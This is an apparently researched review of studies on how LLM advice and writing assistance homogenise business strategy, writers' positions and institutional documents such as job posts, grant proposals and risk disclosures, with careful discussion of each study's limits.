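In the best-known test, *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return* (Romasanta, Thomas and Levina, 2026), seven models chose between two options on each of seven questions that companies face. One question was whether to offer something distinctive (differentiation) or sell a standard product cheaply (commoditization). Another was whether to use AI to help workers (augmentation) or replace them (automation). The other five were about the short or long term, central or local control, competition or collaboration, radical or gradual change, and exploring new business or exploiting existing strengths.

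Nearly all the models preferred differentiation, augmentation and the long term, but they differed on exploration. *AI Strategy Consulting*, a University of Duisburg-Essen summary of the study, reports that ChatGPT leaned towards exploration while other models leaned towards existing strengths. Romasanta and colleagues call the overall pattern "trendslop" and argue that models recommend what sounds modern instead of what suits the company.

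In the press, IBTimes UK's *CEOs Around the World Are Getting the Same Generic Advice From AI* presented the result as a finding about chief executives, but the researchers questioned models and did not track the advice any executive received.

### Rewording the question and describing the company

Romasanta and colleagues tested whether users could remove the sameness by changing their prompts. They reworded the prompts, asked for pros and cons, and described different kinds of company, such as a start-up or a conglomerate. The study included 15,000 simulations, and the models often kept the same preference when the wording changed, as Rogelberg reported in *Meet 'trendslop,' the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (2026). Detailed descriptions of the company weakened the preferences only modestly, according to the University of Duisburg-Essen.

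A model can also appear to favour an option because of where the prompt lists it. Columbia Business School's *No Matter the Question, ChatGPT wants to be First* (2025) reports experiments in which Melanie Brucks and Olivier Toubia asked older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, which of two sets of items was more like a third. The models chose whichever option came first about 63% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the order and wording and averaged the results, the figure fell to 50%.

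Suppose a model has no preference between collaboration and competition as advice for companies, but picks whichever option is listed first 63% of the time. If the prompt always lists collaboration first, the model will appear to favour it. If the options are swapped, the model will pick collaboration only 37% of the time. An order effect of this size could explain a mild preference, but not one that appears in nearly every run.

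Describing the company has a modest effect overall, but the effect may vary widely between cases. *Strategy Trendslop as Parasitic Spontaneous Order* reports a replication with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which a specific description of the organisation made GPT-4o reverse its recommendation. GPT-4o also gave a direct answer 98% of the time, up from 72% with a generic description. The two models differed more when told to argue for the unfashionable side, which Claude failed to do 75% of the time and GPT-4o 27.5%. On one question, Claude still recommended collaboration when told to argue for aggressive competition. The replication had only 240 runs, or about ten for each combination of model, question and prompt, so it shows that context can reverse an answer but not how often it does.

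An experiment by Cody Collier, described in Neely (2026), *When every AI model gives the same advice*, supports the same conclusion. Collier put everyday questions to 65 models and collected 127,918 answers. The models recommended computer science in 90% of their answers about what to study. When told to avoid the obvious answer, they mostly gave the same second answer, as happened with condiments in Parikh's census. Specific details about the person asking did change the advice. A label such as "start-up" or "ministry" may therefore affect the advice much less than the details a consultant would ask for in a first meeting.

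### Recommending both

Most people ask an assistant for a strategy rather than a choice between two words, so the answer can include both options. When Romasanta and colleagues allowed such answers, the models often recommended both, such as a distinctive product at the lowest price. Rogelberg reports that ChatGPT sometimes did this even when asked to choose. Romasanta and colleagues warn that such hybrids leave a company without clear priorities.

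The forced choices therefore probably exaggerate how one-sided a model's strategy documents would be. They may also understate how alike the documents would be, since two companies with opposite needs could each get a plan promising everything. The ministries' drafts might both say that appraisal will support teachers and hold them to account, without saying which aim comes first when a struggling teacher admits to needing help. Head teachers and inspectors would have to decide that themselves, probably differently in the two countries.

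Models seem to help people think of more options. In *More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus*, a randomised trial with 305 MBA students, those who had a model's help came up with more alternatives. A longer list is useful if writers then choose from it rather than put everything in the draft.

### Comparing models with investors

No managers answered the seven questions in Romasanta and colleagues' study, so it can't show that models agree with one another more than managers do. They compare a model to "a freshly minted MBA or junior consultant". If the comparison is fair, a company that replaces its junior consultants with a chatbot may get much the same advice as before.

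*ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (Li and Yu, 2026) does include human answers, but on a narrower subject. ESG refers to a company's environmental, social and governance record, and investors disagree about how much it matters. Li and Yu gave ten models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral the questions from two earlier surveys, one of professional fund managers and one of American retail investors.

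The models were more favourable to ESG than either the fund managers or the retail investors. The fund managers rated the financial importance of environmental and social issues at 2.29 on a scale from 0 to 4, while the models averaged 2.84. A third of the fund managers would not give up any return to improve a company's environmental and social performance, an option no model chose. Retail investors expected ESG funds to earn 1.9 percentage points a year less than the market, while the models predicted a gap of only 0.2 points.

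The models' answers also varied far less than people's. Retail investors' forecasts had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 percentage points, compared with less than 1 for the models'. The models' answers on climate change were all either very or extremely concerned, whereas people's were spread across low, moderate and high concern. The developer's country made little difference to a model's answers.

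Some of this agreement comes from the study's design. Li and Yu used settings that make a model repeat itself. In the fund managers' survey, they also told every model to play the same kind of manager, while the real managers had different employers, clients and careers. Neither choice explains why models from different companies all leaned in the same direction. The surveys can't show whether the models' forecasts are wrong. The models' reasons are more clearly a matter of values than their forecasts are, since the most common reason they gave for investing in ESG funds was that it is the right thing to do.

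This tendency may already affect professional advice. Li and Yu ran an AI detector on more than 36,000 stock analyst reports from 2023 and 2024 to identify analysts who had started using language models. After adopting them, those analysts became more optimistic than their peers about companies with high ESG scores and slightly less optimistic about companies with low scores. Analysts choose when to adopt AI, so something else about their work may have changed at the same time. But the shift matches the models' survey answers.

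### Whose interests come first

Many management decisions involve a dispute over whether an organisation should put shareholders first or also serve employees, customers and the public in their own right. Ontrup, Bush and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Study on LLM Biases Concerning Corporate Social Responsibility*, asked five models to rate statements about this from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree), 100 times each. The table gives the average ratings for three of the statements.

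| Statement | Claude | GPT | Mistral | DeepSeek | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility can be compatible with profit | 7.9 | 8.0 | 7.1 | 8.0 | 8.8 |
| Nothing a firm does matters more than being ethical and responsible | 6.8 | 7.3 | 7.0 | 8.7 | 9.0 |
| Nothing else matters if the stockholders are unhappy | 1.8 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 7.0 | 7.4 |

Ontrup and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's and Llama's answers reflect a more traditional, shareholder-first view. But those two models' answers also agreed most strongly that ethics matters most, and a firm could hardly put both first. The two models may tend to agree with any statement they are given. The models' answers to related statements were also too inconsistent to combine into reliable scores, so Ontrup and colleagues analysed single statements. The split is therefore poor evidence that the models favour different views of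 what a firm is for.

Making a model choose between groups is a better test than asking it to agree with statements. Foster and Rawski, in *Aligning AI Decision-Making with Organizational Values*, had a small Llama model manage an imaginary company through 1,000 decisions about wages, output or pollution. Each option came with figures for what shareholders, employees, consumers and society would gain or lose. Foster and Rawski then looked for the weights θ that best explained the model's choices, using this formula for the value U of an option:

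U = (θ₁W₁^ρ + θ₂W₂^ρ + θ₃W₃^ρ + θ₄W₄^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Each W is one group's welfare, and the four weights add up to 1. The number ρ describes how readily a gain for one group makes up for another's loss. When ρ is 1, the formula is a plain weighted sum. The first row of the table shows the weights when the model had no information about the company. For the other rows, Foster and Rawski gave it the company's industry, type and aims.

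| Type of organisation | Shareholders | Employees | Consumers | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not stated | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Profit-maximising | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Serves all four groups equally | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Non-profit | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

With the default weights and a plain weighted sum, the model would choose $1 of extra profit even if it caused $2 of harm to society, because 0.15 × 2 is less than 0.34. This differs from the high-minded survey answers, much as GPT-5.1's preference for learner-centred principles differed from other models' teacher-led lesson plans. The comparison with the surveys is loose because they used different, mostly larger models.

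When told to maximise profit, the model placed almost no weight on consumers and society but about as much on employees as before. Even after Foster and Rawski trained a copy on 10,000 decisions that favoured only shareholders, it still gave employees a weight of 0.27. Calling the organisation a non-profit changed the weights only a little. The study tested one small model and did not have human managers make the same decisions, but the results suggest that instructions change some defaults much more easily than others.

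Describing an organisation's values to a model can have a large effect on its answers. Ontrup and colleagues had models rate their agreement that responsibility and profit are compatible. Agreement was highest when the models were told that they worked for a company with a cooperative, family-like culture, and lowest when the culture was competitive and results-driven. A ministry that wants a different appraisal policy might therefore do better to state its values than to state that it is a ministry. However, these were questionnaire ratings, and none of the studies here had a model write a personnel policy, a code of conduct or an appraisal scheme.

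### Is it fashion?

Romasanta and colleagues think the models repeat the business writing they learned from, where "differentiation" and "augmentation" sound good and "commoditization" sounds bad. McBride (2026) similarly proposes that models do well or badly at strategic tasks because they follow the frequency of patterns in their training text.

This is plausible, and it would explain why models from rival companies agree. But the strategy study shows only what the models chose, not how often business texts favour each option. Fortier and colleagues found that frequency alone did not predict which metaphor a model would settle on. The theory also doesn't easily explain why the models split over exploration, since innovation is still fashionable and the models were presumably trained on much of the same business writing.

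Post-training might explain some of the answers better. Companies that sell AI have an interest in assistants that talk about helping workers instead of replacing them, and raters may like that answer too. Comparing base and post-trained versions of the same model on the automation question would help separate the effect of post-training from that of business writing.

The wording of the options could also affect which strategy a model chooses. Few companies would call their own strategy commoditization. A discount supermarket would say that it keeps prices low, and business schools teach a respected version of the same idea, called cost leadership. A model that rejects "commoditization" might still recommend low prices to the supermarket. Researchers could test how much the preference depends on the word by offering the same strategies under several names, or by describing them without names.

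### When the popular answer is right

Even if models favour fashionable advice, that advice may be good. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) cites research by Allen and McDonald in which models outperformed people in simplified strategy simulations with clear payoffs. Real strategy rarely has clear payoffs, but the result is a reason not to dismiss a model's advice just because it is conventional.

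In Collier's experiment, 98% of the answers that named an investment for $10,000 named an index fund, which buys a small share of a whole market. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, studied real decisions by customers of an American wealth-management platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini. Those who used it moved 7.6 percentage points of their investment from individual stocks to index funds, which probably made their portfolios more alike. The move also left them better off. Baldinger estimates that it reduced the return they lost through poor diversification by an average of 0.43 percentage points a year, and by 1.01 points for the least diversified.

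Buying an index fund remains sensible when many other people do it, but differentiation works only if competitors do something else. A model that gives every firm in an industry the same idea for standing out has therefore given them bad advice, even if the idea would have worked for one of them alone. The two ministries don't compete in this way, so both could use the same appraisal policy without making it less effective for the other. Their risk is that the policy suits only one of them, or neither. A country where inspectors already judge teachers may need different things from a new policy than one where head teachers do it informally, and neither ministry mentioned its history in its one-line request.

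## What happens to a writer's position when a model drafts or edits?

An official can still add the country's history to an appraisal policy that a model drafted without it. Whether they do may depend on how they use the model. Some people write the text themselves and accept suggested phrases as they type, some ask the model to edit a finished draft, and others ask for the whole document and then correct it. People in the last group may see the model's position before working out their own. Researchers have tested all three approaches, mostly on students and paid online participants who wrote short texts.

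### Accepting suggestions while typing

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) reports an experiment in which 60 people in India and 58 in the United States wrote four short texts in English. Three were about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Some participants wrote alone. The others saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which they could accept by pressing one key.

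Agarwal and colleagues measured how alike the two countries' writing was by turning each text into an embedding and calculating its cosine similarity to every text on the same topic from the other country. The average was 0.48 when both groups wrote alone and 0.54 when both had suggestions. To see which group had moved, they also compared Indians who had suggestions with Americans who wrote alone, and Americans who had suggestions with Indians who wrote alone. Similarity rose in both cases, but by more when the Indians had the suggestions (0.22 standard deviations, compared with 0.12).

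A simple classifier also became less accurate at telling the two countries' texts apart, falling from 83% to 60% on the emails. The emails weren't about food or festivals, so the suggestions probably did more than remove Indian references. These effects are modest, and the similarity tests make them look more certain than they are, because the tests treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent when only 118 people wrote them.

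Participants often ignored the model's suggestions. The first festival it suggested was always Christmas, yet only 5 of the 36 Indians who saw suggestions wrote about Christmas, about the same share as the 3 of 24 who wrote without them. The descriptions changed more than the choice of festival. One person writing alone described Diwali through the worship of the goddess Laxmi, while one with suggestions wrote about lights, sweets and family gatherings. Similarly, an official using a model to draft a plan for teachers to observe each other might keep the plan but describe it in terms that would fit any country.

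Suggestions saved the two groups similar amounts of time, 35% for the Indians and 30% for the Americans. But the Indians accepted more of the suggestions they saw (25%, compared with 19%) and gained less speed from each one.

Suggestions can also influence the sentences that people write themselves. In *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026), 19 people wrote about social media with an assistant and then talked through a replay of the session. Suggestions often appeared before the writers had finished thinking. They would then decide whether they agreed and add their own examples. They felt fully in control because they could always change the text.

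Bhat and colleagues also analysed logs from 1,291 writing sessions. When people saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in their essay were about 4 times as high, and the odds that they wrote about it in their own words were 1.65 times as high. Some of this link could arise because the model bases its suggestions on what the writer has already typed. But that doesn't easily explain why people wrote more about addiction and bullying when the researchers had set the assistant to criticise social media than when they had set it to praise it.

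### Asking for edits

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's edits change a position the writer has already taken. They used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student had revised the essay after receiving an expert's comments. The researchers gave the first drafts and the same comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from improving the whole essay to correcting only its grammar.

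The researchers then computed an embedding for each essay before and after revision, and plotted the embeddings in two dimensions chosen to capture as much of the variation as possible. Each revision appears as an arrow from the old version to the new one. The arrows for students' revisions were short and pointed in many directions, while those for models' revisions were longer and mostly pointed the same way, towards an area that contained no student essays. The shifts were largest when a model had to complete or expand an essay, but they remained when it had to correct only the grammar.

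A long arrow doesn't prove that the argument changed, because embeddings also reflect style. The models used far fewer pronouns than the students and many more adjectives, which made the essays more formal and less personal. But some edits clearly changed the argument. One student thought America might not be ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". When asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the student's reason. This part of the analysis was qualitative, so it doesn't show how often models reverse a point.

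The grammar request was also somewhat unclear, because the expert's comments included with it could concern claims and evidence. The comments probably don't explain the shift, since including them generally made the models' changes smaller. A bigger limitation is that the students were revising their own work and knew what they had meant. A professional copy-editor would be a fairer comparison for the models, and might also push many writers towards one house style.

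Even a small edit can change what a policy requires. If a draft says that head teachers "may observe" lessons and the model shortens this to "observe", the sentence is still grammatical, but observing lessons is now a duty rather than an option.

### Asking for a full draft

In another experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They chose 45 at random to write without a model and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Of those 55, 28 had the model write less than 40% of their essay, if any, and the rest relied on it heavily. Another model then classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people who wrote alone. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of the essays written alone had been neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' essays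 would have been.

Access to the model was assigned at random, but participants chose how much to use it. People with no firm opinion may have relied on it more, and they might have written neutral essays without it. Comparing all 55 people who had access with all 45 who didn't would avoid this problem.

The participants' choices can't explain everything. When the researchers plotted the essays' embeddings, the heavy users' essays formed a tight cluster in an area with no essays by people who wrote alone. Because participants were assigned to groups at random, the people without access should have included many who would have relied on a model if they could, yet none of them wrote an essay like those in the cluster. The model therefore changed the texts, but how much it changed the positions in them is less certain. Heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice,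 yet they were about as satisfied as everyone else.

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) compares paragraphs people wrote themselves with paragraphs a model wrote for them. In the main study, 1,501 British adults each responded to three political proposals by rating their agreement from 0 to 100, listing their reasons as bullet points and writing a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a new paragraph from the rating, the bullet points or the participant's paragraph. Participants could edit the result until it reflected their opinion. They edited only 23% of the paragraphs, usually lightly, and preferred the model's version to their own 63% of the time.

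About 10,000 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing how they had been written. With a model's help, writers came across as more extreme (by 4.5 points out of 100) and more confident (by 7.8 points). The change was larger when the writer had supplied less. Across 20 ratings, the average shift was 10.5 points when the model had only the agreement score and 10.2 when it had the bullet points. It fell to 6.0 when the model "improved" a full paragraph and 4.8 when it "rewrote" one. Bullet points helped surprisingly little, even though they contained the writer's reasons. An official who lists a policy's main points and asks a model for a draft may therefore have less control over it than one would expect.

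Models made writers more neutral in one experiment and more extreme in the other, probably because of what the writers gave them. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, the models always received a position, and their text supported it more forcefully than the writer's had. In the happiness experiment, a heavy user could give the model the question without an answer, which left the position up to the model. The experiments also used different topics and mostly different models, so this explanation needs a direct test. If it is right, an official who asks for a policy based on peer observation may get an overstated case for it, while one who hasn't decided on an approach may get a compromise that nobody chose.

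An experiment with a deliberately biased assistant gives a better idea of how much of a model's slant stays in the writer's final text. For *Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026), 123 students each wrote a career plan for a fictional graduate. The graduates' biographies came in pairs that differed only in name and pronouns. The researchers scored each plan by the share of its sentences that showed the person as independent or ambitious instead of warm or cooperative. The table gives the average score for men minus the average for women.

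| Who wrote the plans | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|
| Model told to follow gender stereotypes, alone | 0.34 |
| Students with that model | 0.24 |
| Students without a model | 0.12 |
| Students with a model told to avoid stereotypes | 0.03 |

Students who used the biased model wrote plans that were less slanted than the model's own, but twice as slanted as the plans students wrote without help. The other assistant seems to have reduced a bias that students showed when writing alone, so a model's influence isn't always harmful. Each group of students wrote only about 20 plans for men and 20 for women, so the exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain.

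### Better texts, less variety

A model can improve each text while making the texts more alike. Doshi and Hauser (2024), an early study that Abdulhai and colleagues cite, found this effect in short stories written with AI help.

Röttger and colleagues found one way a model's help can make writers seem more alike. People whose own paragraphs made them seem unusually unconfident gained 18.3 points in perceived confidence with a model's help, while people who already seemed very confident gained only 2.6. Larger gains for the people who started lowest raise the average and narrow the range. Readers' ratings varied less for the AI-assisted paragraphs on 22 of the 29 characteristics they judged.

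The ministry with little in writing about appraisal might similarly gain the most from a model's draft. Its official would have good reason to sign a policy better than the ministry could easily have written. Only someone who compared many ministries' policies would notice the loss of variety, which would mainly harm other countries looking for a different approach to copy.

### Does the writer's opinion change too?

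Someone can sign a document without believing everything in it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested whether writers also come to agree with a model. They asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others used an assistant based on GPT-3, an early model, with hidden instructions to argue for one side. The assistant affected both people's posts and their answers in a later survey.

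Mor Naaman, a Cornell information scientist who worked on that study, published a follow-up with his team in March 2026. It involved more than 2,500 people and covered subjects such as the death penalty and voting by felons. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw slanted suggestions, including those who accepted none, moved almost half a point towards the model's position on a five-point scale. About three-quarters of the people who had an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Naaman told Scientific American that warning people before or after they wrote didn't prevent the shift.

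The researchers had told these assistants to take a side, which a ministry's assistant normally wouldn't do. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether such an instruction matters by having American voters discuss a policy issue with a model. Models told to argue for one side moved voters' attitudes by more than 10 percentage points compared with models without that instruction. When the model had no such instruction, Aldahoul and colleagues detected no effect on attitudes, and could rule out any effect as large as the minimum they had decided in advance would matter. On this evidence, a model's ordinary political leanings do little to persuade the people who talk to it.

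Findings about conversation may not apply well to co-writing, however. Warnings seem to work better in conversation. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a chatbot that argued against people's misconceptions was 23–28% less persuasive when they were told it was biased against their party. Perhaps people argue with a chatbot as they would with an opponent, but treat a suggestion in their own document as something they might have written. The warnings in the two settings also differed in content, which may explain part of the gap.

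A slanted chatbot doesn't affect everyone the same way. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Democrats moved towards the views of both liberal and conservative chatbots on topics that conservatives usually support, but a conservative chatbot had no significant effect on Republicans, who may have agreed with it already.

No one has yet run an experiment in which people write institutional documents with an ordinary assistant and then have their opinions measured. For now, there is stronger evidence that a model's defaults enter the text than that they change the writer's mind. The text alone could matter, since head teachers have to follow a policy whether or not its author believes in it.

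### Officials, lawyers and teachers

Most participants in these experiments had little to lose if the text misrepresented them, whereas an official has to defend a policy to a minister and a lawyer can lose a case. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that people may check and edit more carefully when more is at stake.

Expertise should help too, but knowing the subject may not be enough. Röttger and colleagues' main results held when they excluded cases in which writers reported low knowledge of the issue, low personal importance or low confidence in their view. However, rating oneself as knowledgeable is much weaker evidence of expertise than years of legal practice. Two non-experimental comparisons also suggest that models influence professionals. Stock analysts' forecasts moved towards the models' positions on ESG after the analysts apparently began using AI, and scientists who let models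 write their peer reviews stressed different criteria from colleagues who wrote their own.

House rules give a model more to work with, such as the old policy, the relevant law and a template. In the British experiment, the average shift roughly halved when the model had a full paragraph instead of a score, which suggests that this extra material should reduce the model's influence but not remove it. Rules also help only with what they cover. For example, a template may require a section on appeals but leave open whether the panel can consider a teacher's illness.

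A reviewer can correct what the writer missed, but may also find a polished draft convincing. In a follow-up by Röttger and colleagues, readers could send part of a 20p stake to a paragraph's author, who might return more than they sent. Readers sent 1.56p more on average when a model had helped with the paragraph. In another follow-up, AI-assisted paragraphs changed readers' opinions more than paragraphs people wrote alone. A senior lawyer reviewing a contract would know more than these readers, but a reviewer who sees only the final version can't tell which parts the writer decided and which the model supplied.

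Professionals are probably least swayed by a model's suggestions where they already know what they want. A teacher will notice a lesson that doesn't suit the class, and a lawyer may spot the wrong country's statute, much as most Indian participants ignored the suggestion of Christmas. But a long policy contains many details its author has no opinion about, such as how many levels a scoring rubric should have. The individual targets in the ministries' drafts may be among them.

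## Have institutions' documents become more alike since 2022?

If models' defaults survive editing, the documents that organisations adopt should have grown more alike since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. But organisations copied one another's documents long before that. To show that models contributed, researchers need to show that documents converged faster than they otherwise would have, or that documents written with models converged more than the rest. Much of the evidence so far comes from job posts, grant proposals, company reports and peer reviews, which organisations produce in large numbers and fairly standard forms.

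### Why organisations wrote alike before chatbots

In 1983, the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same field grow alike even when this doesn't make them work any better. They called the tendency institutional isomorphism and described three routes to it:

- Coercive: a law or a funder requires the same thing of everyone. If a development bank lends only to ministries that complete its template, every borrower's plan will have the same headings.
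- Mimetic: an organisation that is unsure what to do copies one that seems successful, sometimes through a consultant who has already sold the same plan elsewhere.
- Normative: people with the same professional training take the same idea of good practice to every job.

Contract boilerplate spreads because lawyers learn in training which clauses to expect, and because they copy clauses from earlier contracts. Copying is quick, and courts have often already interpreted the wording.

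A ministry that asks an AI model for an appraisal policy is also imitating other organisations, but it doesn't know which ones. Without the model, it might have hired the same consultant as its neighbour.

American universities' AI policies show that documents can converge quickly under shared pressure. In *Governing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, LaFrance (2026) compared the policies and guidance of 50 flagship state universities, collected in 2025. Earlier research had stressed differences between universities, but LaFrance found a common arrangement in which instructors usually decide what students may do in their own courses, while the university controls data protection, approved tools and risk. LaFrance suggests that the universities reached similar answers because they have similar regulators, reputational risks and internal structures, and links this to DiMaggio and Powell's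 theory. This explanation does not depend on anyone having used a chatbot to write the policies.

*The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) cites a 2017 finding by Dyer and colleagues that US companies' annual reports were already getting longer and more redundant. Researchers who only compared reports from 2019 and 2024 could mistake the continuation of this trend for an effect of ChatGPT.

### An experiment with job posts

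Random assignment avoids most of this problem, because two randomly chosen groups face the same laws, fashions and trends. Wiles and Horton (2024), in *More, but Worse*, studied an experiment on a large website where employers hire freelancers. In June and July 2023, the site randomly offered some new employers a first draft of their job post, which a model wrote from a one- or two-sentence description. The rest wrote their own. The experiment covered 181,962 employers, who published 50,125 posts.

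Employers who were offered a draft accepted it for 75% of their posts and barely edited it. Wiles and Horton scored how closely each published post matched the model's draft, from 0 (no shared elements) to 1 (identical texts). Posts by employers who took the draft averaged 0.89. Wiles and Horton also had the model write drafts for the other group, which those employers never saw. Their posts scored only about 0.3 against these drafts, so the high score isn't just a result of the two texts describing the same job.

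Wiles and Horton measured how generic each post was by averaging the similarity between its embedding and those of all the other posts in the experiment. The average score was 0.753 for employers who weren't offered a draft and 0.014 higher for those who were. That increase is about a tenth of the whole range, which ran from 0.67 for the most unusual post to 0.81 for the most typical. It probably understates the effect of using a draft, because some employers who were offered one declined it.

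Some of the increase may have other causes. The offer made employers about 20% more likely to publish a post, so the two groups may have advertised somewhat different jobs. The offer also made posts more similar in length, which may have raised their similarity scores. The median rose from 56 words to 88, while posts that would have been very long became shorter.

The generic posts seem to have worked less well. They attracted about 5% more applications but were 18% less likely to lead to a hire, and the total number of hires didn't change. Part of the fall in the hiring rate came from employers who wouldn't otherwise have posted and may have been less serious about hiring. Lost detail may explain some of the rest. In an example from MIT Sloan, a request for a programmer with at least four years' experience who knows Python and Julia becomes a request for an experienced go-getter. Wiles and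 Horton (2025) estimate in *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* that the cost to jobseekers and others was six times the value of the time employers saved.

This is strong evidence that offering people a model's draft can make real documents more alike, even when money depends on them. But employers who weren't offered a draft spent only eight minutes on a job post. A ministry would spend much longer on an appraisal policy, and several people would have to approve it.

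### Grant proposals

Scientists put far more work into a grant proposal, and their careers may depend on it. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines proposals to the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and National Institutes of Health (NIH). It covers about 5,700 confidential proposals from two large universities, including rejected ones, and the public summaries of about 131,000 awarded grants. All the proposals and grants had start dates between 2021 and 2025.

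Qian and colleagues estimated the LLM share of each summary from its word frequencies. They then measured its distinctiveness, meaning its average distance from everything the same agency had funded the year before, and ranked the summaries in each year from 0 (most typical) to 100 (most distinctive). Finally, they fitted this equation to the data:

distinctiveness = β × LLM share + δ × log(funding) + year + field + investigator

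The last three terms give each year, field and investigator a separate baseline, so β measures how distinctiveness changes with LLM share among the same investigator's projects. Comparing different investigators could mislead, because scientists who like chatbots might always have proposed more conventional research.

At both agencies, confidential proposals and awards with higher LLM shares were less distinctive. Awards at the 75th percentile of LLM share ranked lower in distinctiveness than those at the 25th, by about 5 percentile points at the NSF and 4 at the NIH. For example, an NSF project in the middle of the ranking would drop from the 50th to the 45th percentile. That is a small change for one project, but it could matter if thousands of projects move in the same direction.

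An LLM's wording might make different projects look alike, so Qian and colleagues tested whether this explained the result. They took 6,000 summaries from 2021 for each agency and had GPT-3.5 reduce each one to bullet points, then expand it into a full text again. This changed the language substantially but roughly preserved the ideas. Average distinctiveness stayed almost the same, so LLM-assisted projects probably rank lower in distinctiveness because of what the scientists proposed to do.

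The test doesn't show that the model suggested those ideas. A scientist might carefully write an unusual proposal and let a chatbot draft a routine follow-up study. The routine proposal would then have a higher LLM share and a lower rank, even if the chatbot had no influence on its content. Qian and colleagues raise this possibility and describe their results as correlations. The result also depends somewhat on how they estimated the LLM share. When they used Gemini's vocabulary instead of GPT-3.5's, the link with distinctiveness was no longer statistically significant, perhaps because many scientists had written their proposals before that version of Gemini existed.

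Because the study ranks projects within each year, it also can't show whether proposals as a whole have become less varied since 2022. The average rank is always about 50, however similar the proposals are. The study does show that projects with more LLM text more closely resemble what the agency recently funded.

Applicants to the NIH may have a reason to keep their proposals conventional. NIH proposals at the 75th percentile of LLM share were about 4 percentage points more likely to be funded than those at the 25th. There was no such link at the NSF. Qian and colleagues speculate that NIH reviewers may favour safe projects that will clearly produce several papers, and that LLMs help applicants fit that pattern. If applicants come to believe this, they may write more conventional proposals even when they have a more original idea, much as organisations in DiMaggio and Powell's theory copy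 those that seem successful. But the NIH has also discouraged heavy use of AI, announcing in July 2025 that it would not treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicants' own original work.

### Company reports and earnings calls

US public companies must describe their risks in their annual reports, and some now have AI write the first draft. *AI Is Reshaping Financial Reporting and How Company Leadership is Catching Up* (Slack-Jorgensen, 2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that ON Semiconductor and Hewlett Packard Enterprise do this for their quarterly and annual filings, and that executives edit the result. ON Semiconductor's finance chief described the request as "Write the whole section for me".

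Esade's *When AI writes risk* describes a study by researchers at Esade, a Spanish business school, and Cattolica University of Milan, who analysed more than 5 million sentences about risk from US companies' filings between 2019 and 2024. AI-generated sentences rose by 38% after ChatGPT's release. Risk sections with more AI text were shorter and easier to read, but also more standardized, more repetitive from year to year and less specific to the company. After filings with more AI text came out, investors traded less, and prices moved less and adjusted more slowly.

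The researchers suggest that investors may have reacted less because standard language makes it harder to spot what is new, or because they stopped reading risk sections closely, expecting to learn little. Another possible explanation is that some companies had little new to report, so they could safely let a model write the section, and investors would have had little to react to whoever wrote it.

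If the 38% figure is a relative increase, the method must have labelled some sentences as AI-generated before ChatGPT existed. Many of these were probably false alarms, and a detector might easily mistake legal boilerplate for a model's prose. If this one did, part of the link between AI text and standard language would come from the detector's errors rather than the companies' use of AI.

At the same time, AI itself became a new risk for companies to disclose. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) traces how AI spread through the risk sections of US annual reports. According to *The AI Risk Observatory*, an analysis of more than 30,000 US filings found steep growth in mentions of AI risk, but little specific detail about what companies were doing to reduce it. If thousands of companies add a vague paragraph on the same subject, their risk sections will grow more alike even if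 none of them use AI to write it.

Research on earnings calls, in which managers present their latest results to investors and answer questions, has found mixed effects of AI text on the market. *More Than Human* examined calls from 2015 to 2024 and found that more AI-generated language was associated with larger stock market reactions and smaller errors in analysts' forecasts. The benefits were greater when the chief executive usually spoke unclearly or in an inconsistent tone. The study used instrumental variables, a method that relies on a factor that affects the outcome only through a company's use of AI, and concluded that the AI language probably caused the improvement.

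In *The Influence of AI-Like Text on Responses To Disclosure*, Irons (2025) found a result closer to Esade's. The tone of AI-like passages was less strongly linked to share prices than that of other passages, which suggests that investors may give AI-like text less weight. These findings can't all hold for every kind of company document, but a model might help a manager who explains things badly and still remove useful detail from a risk section that a legal team would have written well.

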